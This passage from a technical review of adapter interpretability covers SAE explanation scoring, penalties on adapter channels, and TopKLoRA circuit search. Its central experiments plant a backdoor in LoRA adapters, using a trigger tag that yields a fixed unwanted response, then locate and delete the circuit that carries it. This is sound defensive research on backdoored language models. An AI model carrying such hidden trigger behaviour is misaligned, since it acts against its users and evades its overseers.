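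The choice of judge also matters. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, the correlation between a model's accuracy and people's accuracy across features ranged from 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. Miller and colleagues used the same small model as their judge, though on a different task, and this is another reason they could have missed an effect of the penalty. Stronger judges seem to agree more closely with each other. *C²R* reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.

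Other details of the procedure can affect scores more than the SAE does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices such as the text corpus and the examples sampled account for most of the variation in scores. The way a test presents its extracts can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this problem on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their explanations. Its stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 usually centred activating extracts on the strongest activation. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using any explanation, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

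Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. With randomly placed marks on the inactive extracts, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer reliably beat the judges. The judges also rarely followed the middle-token cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, so their scores may still reflect the explanations. Shuffling the explanations among features is a simple way to check this. On texts cut at random points, one judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it used the right explanations and at 0.013 with shuffled ones.

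Even a valid explanation may describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. The explanation scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially for larger models. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell to nearly chance.

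SAE features from random networks may get high explanation scores because a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore learn features that fire on one or a few words, and these are easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the explanation scores didn't reflect that difference. A useful baseline for an adapter would be its channels before training, when their read directions are random.

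### A penalty can't be its own test

Low correlations after training with a decorrelation penalty show only that the penalty worked. The same is true of low overlap after training with an orthogonality penalty. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) uses near-orthogonality both to design SAEs and to evaluate them, so its evaluation could favour its own design even if nobody could describe the features.

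In the French-and-questions adapter, for example, the mixed channels can be just as uncorrelated as the original ones. Overlap is also a poor predictor of how reliably a feature fires. In the SAE that Tian and colleagues examined most closely, a feature's largest cosine with another feature correlated at only 0.06 with how often it fired on suitable new texts.

The choice of test examples can also make the evaluation circular. Difficult inactive extracts are useful, but finding them through channels with similar write directions can bias the score. An orthogonality penalty leaves fewer similar channels, so the extracts become easier and the score rises even if every channel still responds to the same things. Researchers can avoid this by choosing extracts by text similarity instead.

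An independent test must use new data, measure something outside the training loss, and be able to show the penalised adapter doing worse. Predicting a channel's activations from an explanation meets these conditions if the examples are chosen fairly. Predicting the effect of deleting a channel also meets them, and tests the write direction as well as the read direction.

### Rank-1 adapters for reasoning

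The most detailed study of single adapter channels used no penalty. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They added a one-channel adapter to each of the seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers, making 448 channels in total. The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

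| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores are consistent with a 30-problem test. If so, the 73% is a gain of 8 problems divided by a gain of 11. The exact percentage is uncertain with so few problems, but the adapters clearly recovered most of the improvement.

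With one channel per adapter, the change-of-basis matrix $M$ is a single number, so each channel's directions are fixed apart from scale and sign. Channels in different matrices can't be mixed, because they add to different outputs. Someone interpreting the channels therefore doesn't have to worry that an equally valid set would lead to a different conclusion.

Ward and colleagues collected the 64 contexts in the training data that activated each channel most. GPT-5-mini then explained each channel in up to ten words and classified it as cleanly monosemantic, broad but consistent, or polysemantic. It judged 22% of the 448 channels cleanly monosemantic. Neurons from the original model's MLP blocks were monosemantic about as often, though the adapter channels fired more on mathematical symbols, solutions and the language of reasoning. In the paper's selected examples, one channel fired on the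 word "Wait" and another on single-letter variables.

Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 activations together. About 2,000 of its entries weren't dead, and GPT-5-mini judged 62% of these cleanly monosemantic and another 22% broad but consistent. The adapters' combined activity evidently contains many patterns that are easier to describe than the individual channels.

GPT-5-mini classified each channel from the same examples it had used to write the explanation, without having to predict anything about new texts, so these percentages aren't explanation scores in the usual sense. The 22% may be too high, because the 64 strongest contexts are a tiny part of the activity of a channel that is active on nearly every token. It could be too low if some channels have one clear meaning for positive activations and another for negative ones, and the contexts included both. No SAE was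 trained on the activations of untrained adapters, so it is unclear how much of the 62% depends on what the adapters learned.

The evidence from interventions is weaker. Deleting single channels changed the model's output, most strongly when the channels were in certain middle and late layers. But amplifying channels to steer the model gave inconclusive results. Channels had to be amplified to more than 50 times their normal activation to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and go back over its work.

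Still, the study shows that a well-defined channel can remain polysemantic. Masiak and colleagues explain this by saying that one direction has to carry the whole update. That is slightly too strong for adapters spread over 448 matrices, because each channel carries only the update to its own matrix. But even the update to a single matrix can evidently involve more than one concept.

### What penalties have changed so far

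Most measurements of single channels come from SAEs and image models. Because these measurements use different scores, we can compare only the direction of the results.

| What the method penalised | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between SAE write directions (Miller and colleagues) | Matching extracts to explanations | No significant difference |
| | Inserting a different feature | More successful |
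| Closest overlaps between SAE write directions (Korznikov and colleagues) | Predicting activation from explanations | About the same |
| Overlap between SAE features active together (Nelson and colleagues) | Similarity of directions across seeds | Slightly lower |
| Inconsistent use of SAE features across samples (*C²R*) | Predicting activation from explanations | No significant difference |
| Lack of spatial locality in an image model (Ranka and colleagues) | Monosemanticity of neurons | Unchanged |
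| Activations that TopK discards (Jacquier and colleagues) | Monosemanticity of SAE features for images | Higher |

Orthogonality helped with inserting features but not with explaining them, plausibly because these penalties acted on write directions, while explanation scores depend on when a feature fires, and so on its read direction. Miller and colleagues also started every run from the same pretrained SAE, and the features they report kept the same position in the dictionary at every penalty strength, so those features may have had their meanings before the penalty was applied. But the starting point can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues applied their penalty from the start of training.

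The only clear improvement in monosemanticity came from a penalty on activations. Decorrelation also acts on activations, so it is worth testing properly, although the two penalties have quite different effects. The experiments with Decorrelated Policy Optimization didn't score explanations of individual neurons. For usage penalties, researchers have mostly measured balance, dead channels and how often experts are selected, which don't show what a channel responds to.

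Stability across seeds needs to be measured separately from explanation scores. In their earlier study of SAEs trained with different seeds, Paulo and Belrose found that most features without a close match in the other SAE had low or average explanation scores, but a significant fraction scored highly.

The evidence for TopKLoRA has the same gap. Masiak and colleagues say a preliminary 2025 version of their work reported initial automated interpretability results, but the full paper doesn't study single channels.

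### The missing comparison

A controlled comparison would train the same adapter with every combination of the penalties switched on and off, which would also show how they interact. Three penalties give eight combinations, so five seeds for each would require 40 adapters. This is realistic, since Masiak and colleagues trained 75 adapters with a planted behaviour.

The unit of comparison should be the adapter, since channels from the same training run aren't independent. Suppose the average explanation score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds. Comparing five adapters with five others would give a margin of error of about 0.04. In the full design, each penalty is on in 20 adapters and off in 20, which reduces the margin to about 0.02 if the penalty's effect is similar across combinations.

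To keep the scoring blind, the researchers would mix the channels from all the adapters and hide which adapter each came from. One model would write the explanations and another would judge them on new texts, using activations of every strength. Shuffled explanations and untrained channels would provide baseline scores that reflect no real understanding. People should also check a sample that includes some known matches and mismatches, as Tian and colleagues did.

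The results should also include the task loss and the number of dead channels. Ranka and colleagues found that their training method increased the share of dead SAE features 19-fold. If a penalty kills the channels that are hardest to explain, the average score will rise even though none of the remaining channels has become clearer.

Interventions also need a blind test. The researchers could delete one channel, show a judge the model's answers before and after, and ask which of several explanations fits the change. To measure stability, they could match channels between training runs with different seeds by their activations on the same texts, then count how many have a close counterpart.

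Plain LoRA allows an experiment that needs no retraining. Researchers could take one trained adapter, rewrite it in a basis with uncorrelated activations and orthogonal write directions, and score both versions alongside versions in several random bases. Since all the versions compute the same function, any consistent difference in scores would come from the choice of channels. This wouldn't work for TopKLoRA, where changing the basis changes the output.

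The adapters released by interpretable-finetuning already cover part of the TopK experiment, with five seeds for each of three layer choices. All 15 list the same penalties at the same strengths, and the model card has no explanation scores. Retraining them with the three penalty weights set to zero would supply the missing control group for the penalties' combined effect, though not for each penalty separately.

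## Do these methods make learned circuits easier to interpret?

TopK selection can make an adapter's circuits much smaller, so there is less to explain. No comparable evidence exists for the decorrelation, orthogonality and usage penalties. The small circuits remain unexplained, because Masiak and colleagues tested what their circuits do as a whole but did not work out what each channel contributes.

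### What would count as an easier circuit

An interpretable circuit should be small, and both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Reporting its size as a percentage of the adapter can mislead, since 5% of 10,000 channels is still 500 channels to interpret.

A circuit should also be specific, meaning that a random set of the same size wouldn't pass the same test. Suppose a behaviour needs 10 of an adapter's 100 channels and fails if any one of them is missing. Deleting 90 channels at random will almost certainly remove at least one of those 10 and so break the behaviour. Showing that a circuit of 90 channels is necessary therefore tells us very little about where the behaviour is.

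Finally, a person has to be able to explain the parts well enough to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

### From channels to circuits in TopKLoRA

TopKLoRA's update, $\frac{\alpha}{r} B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax))$, uses only the $k$ channels with the largest positive activations on each token. Masiak and colleagues add it to seven matrices in each adapted layer, four in the attention block and three in the MLP block.

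Channels on the last matrix of the attention or MLP block write directly to the model's running state. The others change the attention pattern, the values attention copies, or the MLP's hidden activations, so they affect the running state only through the frozen model's computation. Adapters in later layers read from that state, so an early channel can help activate a later one.

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with adapters on one layer, on nine consecutive layers or on every layer. For Gemma, these setups have 448, 4,032 and 11,648 channels. In all three models, about one channel in eight is active on each token.

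Masiak and colleagues trained each adapter on a mix of 10,000 ordinary instructions marked with a harmless tag and paired with helpful answers, and 500 copies of those instructions marked with a trigger tag and paired with a fixed, unwanted response. They trained every configuration with five random seeds. The adapters gave the unwanted response to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it.

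### Finding and testing a circuit

The search starts with 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. Let $Y^+$ be the planted response and $Y^-$ the ordinary answer. The margin

$$\mu = \log p(Y^+) - \log p(Y^-)$$

measures how strongly the model favours the planted response on the triggered prompt. The method moves all the channel activations gradually from their values under the harmless tag, $a^-$, to their values under the trigger, $a^+$, and averages the gradient of the margin along the way. The score of channel $i$ is

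$$s_i = \sum_t (a^+_{ti} - a^-_{ti})\;\overline{\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial a_{ti}}}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens and the bar marks the average. If a channel's activation rises from 0 to 2 on one token and the average gradient is 0.5, the channel gets credit for 1 unit of margin.

The algorithm then goes through the channels, starting with those whose scores are closest to zero, and removes each one if the remaining channels still pass tests of necessity and sufficiency on 80 other prompts. This produces a ranking with the surviving channels at the top.

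The final test uses 1,000 new triggered prompts. It takes the first channels in the ranking, in steps such as 50, 100, 150 and 200, and stops at the first set that passes both checks:

- For necessity, deleting the set must reduce the planted response to exactly zero out of 1,000.
- For sufficiency, keeping only the set must preserve the response to within two standard errors, comparing the models prompt by prompt. If the smaller model loses the response on some prompts and gains it on none, this allows only about three losses.

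The method doesn't rerun TopK selection when it deletes a channel. If it did, the ninth-strongest channel would replace the deleted one, and the test would measure the effect of replacing a channel rather than removing it.

Zero planted responses on 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Masiak and colleagues therefore repeated each circuit deletion on 4,000 more prompts, and no adapter gave the planted response on more than 3.

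Circuit size depends on the search method as well as the adapter. In an earlier version of the experiment, elimination found a circuit of 20 channels in one single-layer Gemma adapter, while ranking channels by score and taking them in order required 150 or 200. But in one nine-layer adapter, elimination needed 400 channels and ranking needed 200.

### Comparison with dense LoRA

Masiak and colleagues applied the same search to ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model. They didn't train this baseline for Qwen2.5-7B because of its computing cost. A language model scored answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5, and retention is the share of the adapter's improvement that survives deletion of the circuit:

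$$\text{retention} = \frac{s_{deleted} - s_{base}}{s_{intact} - s_{base}}$$

The table gives medians over five seeds. "Random deletion" is how often the planted response still occurs after deleting a random set the same size as the circuit, so a high number means the circuit is specific.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, dense | Circuit size, TopK | Random deletion, dense | Random deletion, TopK | Retention, dense | Retention, TopK |
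|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

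In all 30 pairs of adapters with the same seed, the TopKLoRA adapter had a smaller circuit than the dense one. The advantage is clearest with nine layers, where deleting the TopKLoRA adapter's circuit removed the planted response and left instruction-following almost intact. Deleting the dense adapter's much larger circuit destroyed most of what that adapter had learned.

After deletion, TopKLoRA adapters on several layers gave results close to those of a model never trained on the planted response. On ordinary instructions, nine-layer Gemma adapters scored 3.06 after deletion, compared with 3.14 for adapters trained without any triggered examples.

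The single-layer results are much weaker. Gemma's single-layer adapters scored 2.78 before deletion and 1.66 after it, compared with 1.02 for the base model. Their retention averaged 0.36, with a median of 0.12 and a range of 0 to 0.93. For the smaller Qwen model, the median single-layer circuit covers two thirds of the adapter, and a random set of that size usually removes the planted response as well. Single-layer adapters on Qwen2.5-7B kept their instruction-following, but their retention is harder to measure because they had improved on the base model less.

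Spreading the update over several layers seems to help keep the two behaviours apart. When Masiak and colleagues increased a single-layer Gemma adapter to 1,792 channels, its median retention was 0.45, compared with 0.94 for a nine-layer adapter with 2,016 channels. Having too few channels therefore doesn't explain the single-layer results.

High retention doesn't by itself show that a behaviour has a definite location. With dense adapters on every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median circuit covered 58% of the channels. Deleting it removed the planted response without measurably harming instruction-following, but deleting a random set of the same size also removed the response. These adapters evidently have far more channels than they need for ordinary answers.

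The percentages also make the circuits look smaller than they are. For Gemma, 22.3%, 7.4% and 3.4% correspond to 100, 300 and 400 channels, so the number of channels to interpret rises as the percentage falls. The test sizes were coarse, with 200 the next size below 300. *Circuit Condensation* gives 13 edges as an example of what a computer can check exhaustively, which is far fewer than 300 channels.

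Removing the planted response takes fewer channels than the full circuit contains, because the circuit has to produce the response on its own. Deleting the top 1.2% to 6.8% of TopKLoRA's channels was enough to stop the response, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% for dense LoRA.

### Recovering a planted circuit

A circuit search is easier to trust if it can find a circuit whose location is already known. To create one, Masiak and colleagues trained nine-layer Gemma adapters in which triggered examples could update only the first few channels of each matrix, while ordinary examples could update every channel. Deleting those first few channels removed the planted response on all 4,000 test prompts, so the response depended on them.

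| Designated channels per matrix | Median circuit size | Share of circuit in designated channels | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |
| No restriction | 200 | 11% | 12.5% |

The search found the right region far more often than chance. The last row is a control, which measures overlap with the first eight channels in adapters where any channel could learn the behaviour. It shows that the search does not generally favour those channels.

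When each matrix had one or two designated channels, however, most of the circuit lay outside those channels. The other channels in the circuit were never trained on a triggered example, so they can't be where the adapter stored the response, though they may help to produce it, for instance by supporting the general format of an answer. A channel can therefore belong to a necessary and sufficient circuit without being specific to the behaviour.

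Keeping all the designated channels and removing the rest of the adapter reproduced the response in only 2 of 11 adapters, but some smaller subset of those channels was enough in all 11. The response became reliable with the first 10 to 30 channels and declined as more were added, so some designated channels suppress the response when the rest of the adapter is missing.

Restricting the updates also produced smaller circuits. With eight channels available per matrix, the median circuit size was 50 channels instead of 200. Since 50 was the smallest size tested, the real difference may be larger. This gives anyone who can label the unwanted examples in advance a way to concentrate a circuit without penalising the channels.

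### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same adapter can have several valid circuits. Suppose a response appears whenever the channels supporting it contribute at least 2 units in total, and three channels contribute 1 unit each. Any two channels are sufficient to produce the response. Any two are also necessary as a pair, because deleting both leaves only 1 unit. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are therefore all valid circuits.

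Something similar happens in TopKLoRA. When Masiak and colleagues eliminated channels from the single-layer Gemma adapters in random order instead of weakest first, the median number of surviving channels rose from 18 to 54, and the final circuit grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter.

The surviving sets of channels from different orders overlapped by only 7% to 23%, measured as the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, two sets of 54 channels with 13 in common have an overlap of 14%. These overlaps are several times what would be expected by chance, and 3 to 9 channels were common to all the sets. Every resulting circuit still passed verification.

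An explanation of one such circuit would correctly describe a set of channels that can produce the behaviour, but it could omit others that have the same function in the intact model. The shared core is probably the best place to start, since it doesn't depend on the order of the search.

Masiak and colleagues didn't study individual channels. If their channels were no clearer than the rank-1 channels Ward and colleagues examined, nearly four in five would lack a single clear meaning. They may well be clearer, because TopK selection lets different inputs use different channels, but the size of the circuits doesn't show this.

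The search also requires knowing the trigger, because someone who suspects an adapter but doesn't know what activates it can't build the prompt pairs used to compute the scores. Masiak and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their use of a simple trigger that is always the same short tag.

### What made the circuits smaller?

TopKLoRA adds a ReLU and TopK selection to dense LoRA. A test on nine-layer Gemma adapters with 64 channels per matrix varied the number of active channels, $k$. When $k$ is 64, TopK selection removes nothing, so the ReLU is the only difference from dense LoRA.

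| Active channels per matrix | Seeds with a verified circuit | Median circuit size | Median retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 9.9% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3.7% | 0.97 |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 5.0% | 0.96 |
| 32 | 3 of 3 | 9.9% | 0.94 |
| 64 (ReLU only) | 2 of 3 | 13.7% | 0.73 |

With the ReLU alone, the median circuit was 13.7% of the adapter, compared with 69.4% for dense LoRA in the main experiment. Selecting 8 channels with TopK reduced it to 5.0%. The comparison with dense LoRA is rough because the ReLU and TopK runs used an older setup with a different judge, but most of the reduction seems to occur without TopK selection. Selecting very few channels didn't help, because the search often found no valid circuit.

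A ReLU could have this effect because it gives the channels a fixed basis. A dense adapter has no such basis, so its channels are whatever mixtures training produced. The search deletes these mixtures and may miss a small circuit that would be visible in another basis.

A fairer baseline would therefore rewrite each dense adapter before searching it for circuits, using either the singular vectors of $BA$ or the basis that the decorrelation and orthogonality penalties favour. Using the second basis would also test whether those penalties can make circuits smaller in an adapter without TopK.

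### Did the penalties contribute?

Masiak and colleagues report training TopKLoRA on the task loss only, but the model card from interpretable-finetuning lists all three penalties for Gemma adapters with the same design, learning rate, batch size and training data. The single-layer adapters with seeds 42 and 43 have success rates of 97.0% and 99.2% in the card, and the corresponding adapters in the comparison of gradient estimators have 96.6% and 99.2%. These differences are within the variation between measurements, which is about half a percentage point according to the card. But light penalties might not have changed the success rate, so the similar rates can't establish whether the two sets of adapters were trained with the same loss.

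The penalties might be left over from the preliminary version of TopKLoRA, which appeared at a workshop in 2025. That wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the card's adapters include the ReLU that Masiak and colleagues say they added after that version. These later adapters could have used a different loss.

The training code might not settle the question either. Masiak and colleagues link to one repository, and the model card names a different one, which it describes as private. A training script could also include penalties that a particular run had switched off. The best evidence would be the configuration file saved with each adapter and confirmation that these are the adapters in the paper.

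If the paper describes the loss correctly, small circuits are possible without any of the three penalties, and the results don't measure the penalties' effects. If the card describes the same adapters, the penalties were part of the method, and TopKLoRA differed from dense LoRA in three ways instead of two. The ReLU-only runs wouldn't separate the effects of these differences, because those runs might have included the penalties too.

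Neither the paper nor the card reports an ablation of the penalties, so it is unclear whether the penalties made the circuits smaller. Even in an ablation, five runs per setting might be too few to detect a modest effect, because circuit size ranged from 2.5% to 9.9% among nine-layer Gemma adapters that differed only in their seed.

### Topographic training

Ranka and colleagues did compare models with and without a penalty, though on images and with a different kind of penalty. They arranged the units of each layer on a two-dimensional grid and added the term

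$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}} \lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights of unit $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Expanding the square gives $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + \lVert w_j\rVert^2 - 2\,w_i\cdot w_j$, so the penalty rewards neighbours for pointing in similar directions. An orthogonality penalty does the opposite. The idea comes from *TopoNets* (2025), which applied it to both vision and language models to give them a layout more like that of the brain.

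Ranka and colleagues trained small vision transformers on images from 100 classes, with three seeds per setting. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 neurons that responded most strongly. They copied those neurons' activations from an image of that class into the model as it processed another image, and measured how much the prediction changed. The patching ratio is this change divided by the change from copying the activations of 16 random neurons.

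| Penalty strength α | Patching ratio | Neuron selectivity | Mean distance between the 16 neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

The strongest neurons for a class had a larger effect relative to random neurons as the penalty grew. Selectivity, which is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds to all classes equally, hardly changed. It is scored for each neuron separately and doesn't measure how neurons work together, so it could miss a change in the circuit.

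The evidence for concentration has some gaps. The reported p-value below 0.0001 was calculated by treating 60 combinations of class and seed as separate observations, but they come from only three models per setting. Comparing the three seed averages gave p = 0.082. At α = 0.1, the ratio rose although the 16 neurons were no closer together than before, so spatial clustering can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller network, the ratio never exceeded 1.42. Nobody deleted the neurons to test whether the model needed them to recognise the class.

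The finding about single neurons is also limited, because the selectivity score treats the 100 image classes as the only concepts. A neuron that responded cleanly to fur would count as unselective. Ranka and colleagues also found no change in the selectivity of SAE features, but those SAEs had more than 1,000 features active at a time, which is far too many for a sparse dictionary and impossible for the TopK SAE with $k = 32$ that the paper describes. The result for the neurons themselves doesn't depend on the SAEs.

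### Penalising attention links

A closer parallel to fine-tuning with a penalty comes from Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They trained existing language models further while penalising attention links, through which one token takes in information from another. Each possible link gets a gate $A_{ij}$ that is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens depends on the two tokens. Training then solves

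$$\min_\theta \sum_l E\,\lvert A_l\rvert \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{task} \leq \kappa$$

where $\lvert A_l\rvert$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. This is the GECO approach of Rezende and Viola, with a limit $\kappa$ slightly above the original model's loss. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2, and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which Draye and colleagues trained with LoRA.

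The sparse version of GPT-2 had 0.22% of its attention links open, and the sparse version of OLMo had 0.44%. The sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links to account for 90% of the models' preference for the right answer on several standard tasks. On a letter-copying task, the number of heads needed in one model fell from 61 to 9, and the remaining heads showed a cleaner copying pattern.

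Part of this reduction follows directly from the training, because a model with hundreds of times fewer links will tend to have fewer in its circuits. The number of links fell less in the circuits than in the whole model. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the penalty didn't count heads. Draye and colleagues tested whether the selected parts were enough to preserve the preference, but didn't apply a strict necessity test like the one for TopKLoRA. They also caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

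This is good evidence that a penalty added after pretraining can simplify circuits with little loss in performance. The result may not hold for penalties on latent channels, because closing a link removes a path through the model, while making two channels uncorrelated or orthogonal leaves every path in place.

### Circuits that people have explained

The most thorough explanations come from models with sparse weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the models' performance, and they had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of dense models that predicted code equally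 well.

They then spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out by hand what every part did. One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text is closed with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the place where the text ends.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, longer lists should dilute the average and make the model fail. Longer lists did cause failures in both the full model and the isolated circuit, and dense models of similar ability had the same weakness. Predicting an unexpected failure is a much stronger test of an explanation than identifying the texts that activate a neuron.

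*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Models with sparse weights have to be trained from scratch, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found it difficult to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Barez and colleagues also list unstable training as a main limitation. Early experiments with linking a sparse model to an existing dense one are promising but preliminary. Sparse weights might be practical in an adapter because it is small, although its channels would still read from and write to a dense model.

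### Small circuits in ordinary models

A circuit can be small without regularisation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's ordinary MLP neurons represent its computation as sparsely as SAE features do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

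These neurons come from models trained without an interpretability penalty. Like the channels of TopKLoRA, they follow a nonlinear step, which prevents training from mixing them freely. This fits the ReLU-only result above, where a fixed basis seemed to account for much of the reduction in circuit size.

Any claim that a regulariser makes circuits smaller should be tested with the best available search on both the regularised and the ordinary model. If a weak search finds a circuit of 1,000 neurons in the ordinary model and a better search finds one of 100, then a penalty that reduces the weak search's result to 200 hasn't achieved much.

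SAE-regularised training adds a loss that favours activations an SAE can represent well, so scores from the same SAE may reflect how well the model and the SAE have adapted to each other. Peter Lai, who experimented with the method, therefore trained a new SAE on the regularised model and used it for his measurements. He describes the work as a demonstration that such regularisation is possible, and considers the adapters that Chen and colleagues fit around a frozen SAE more practical. The equivalent precaution for a penalised adapter is to evaluate its circuits with a search that does not use the correlations or angles that the penalty controlled.
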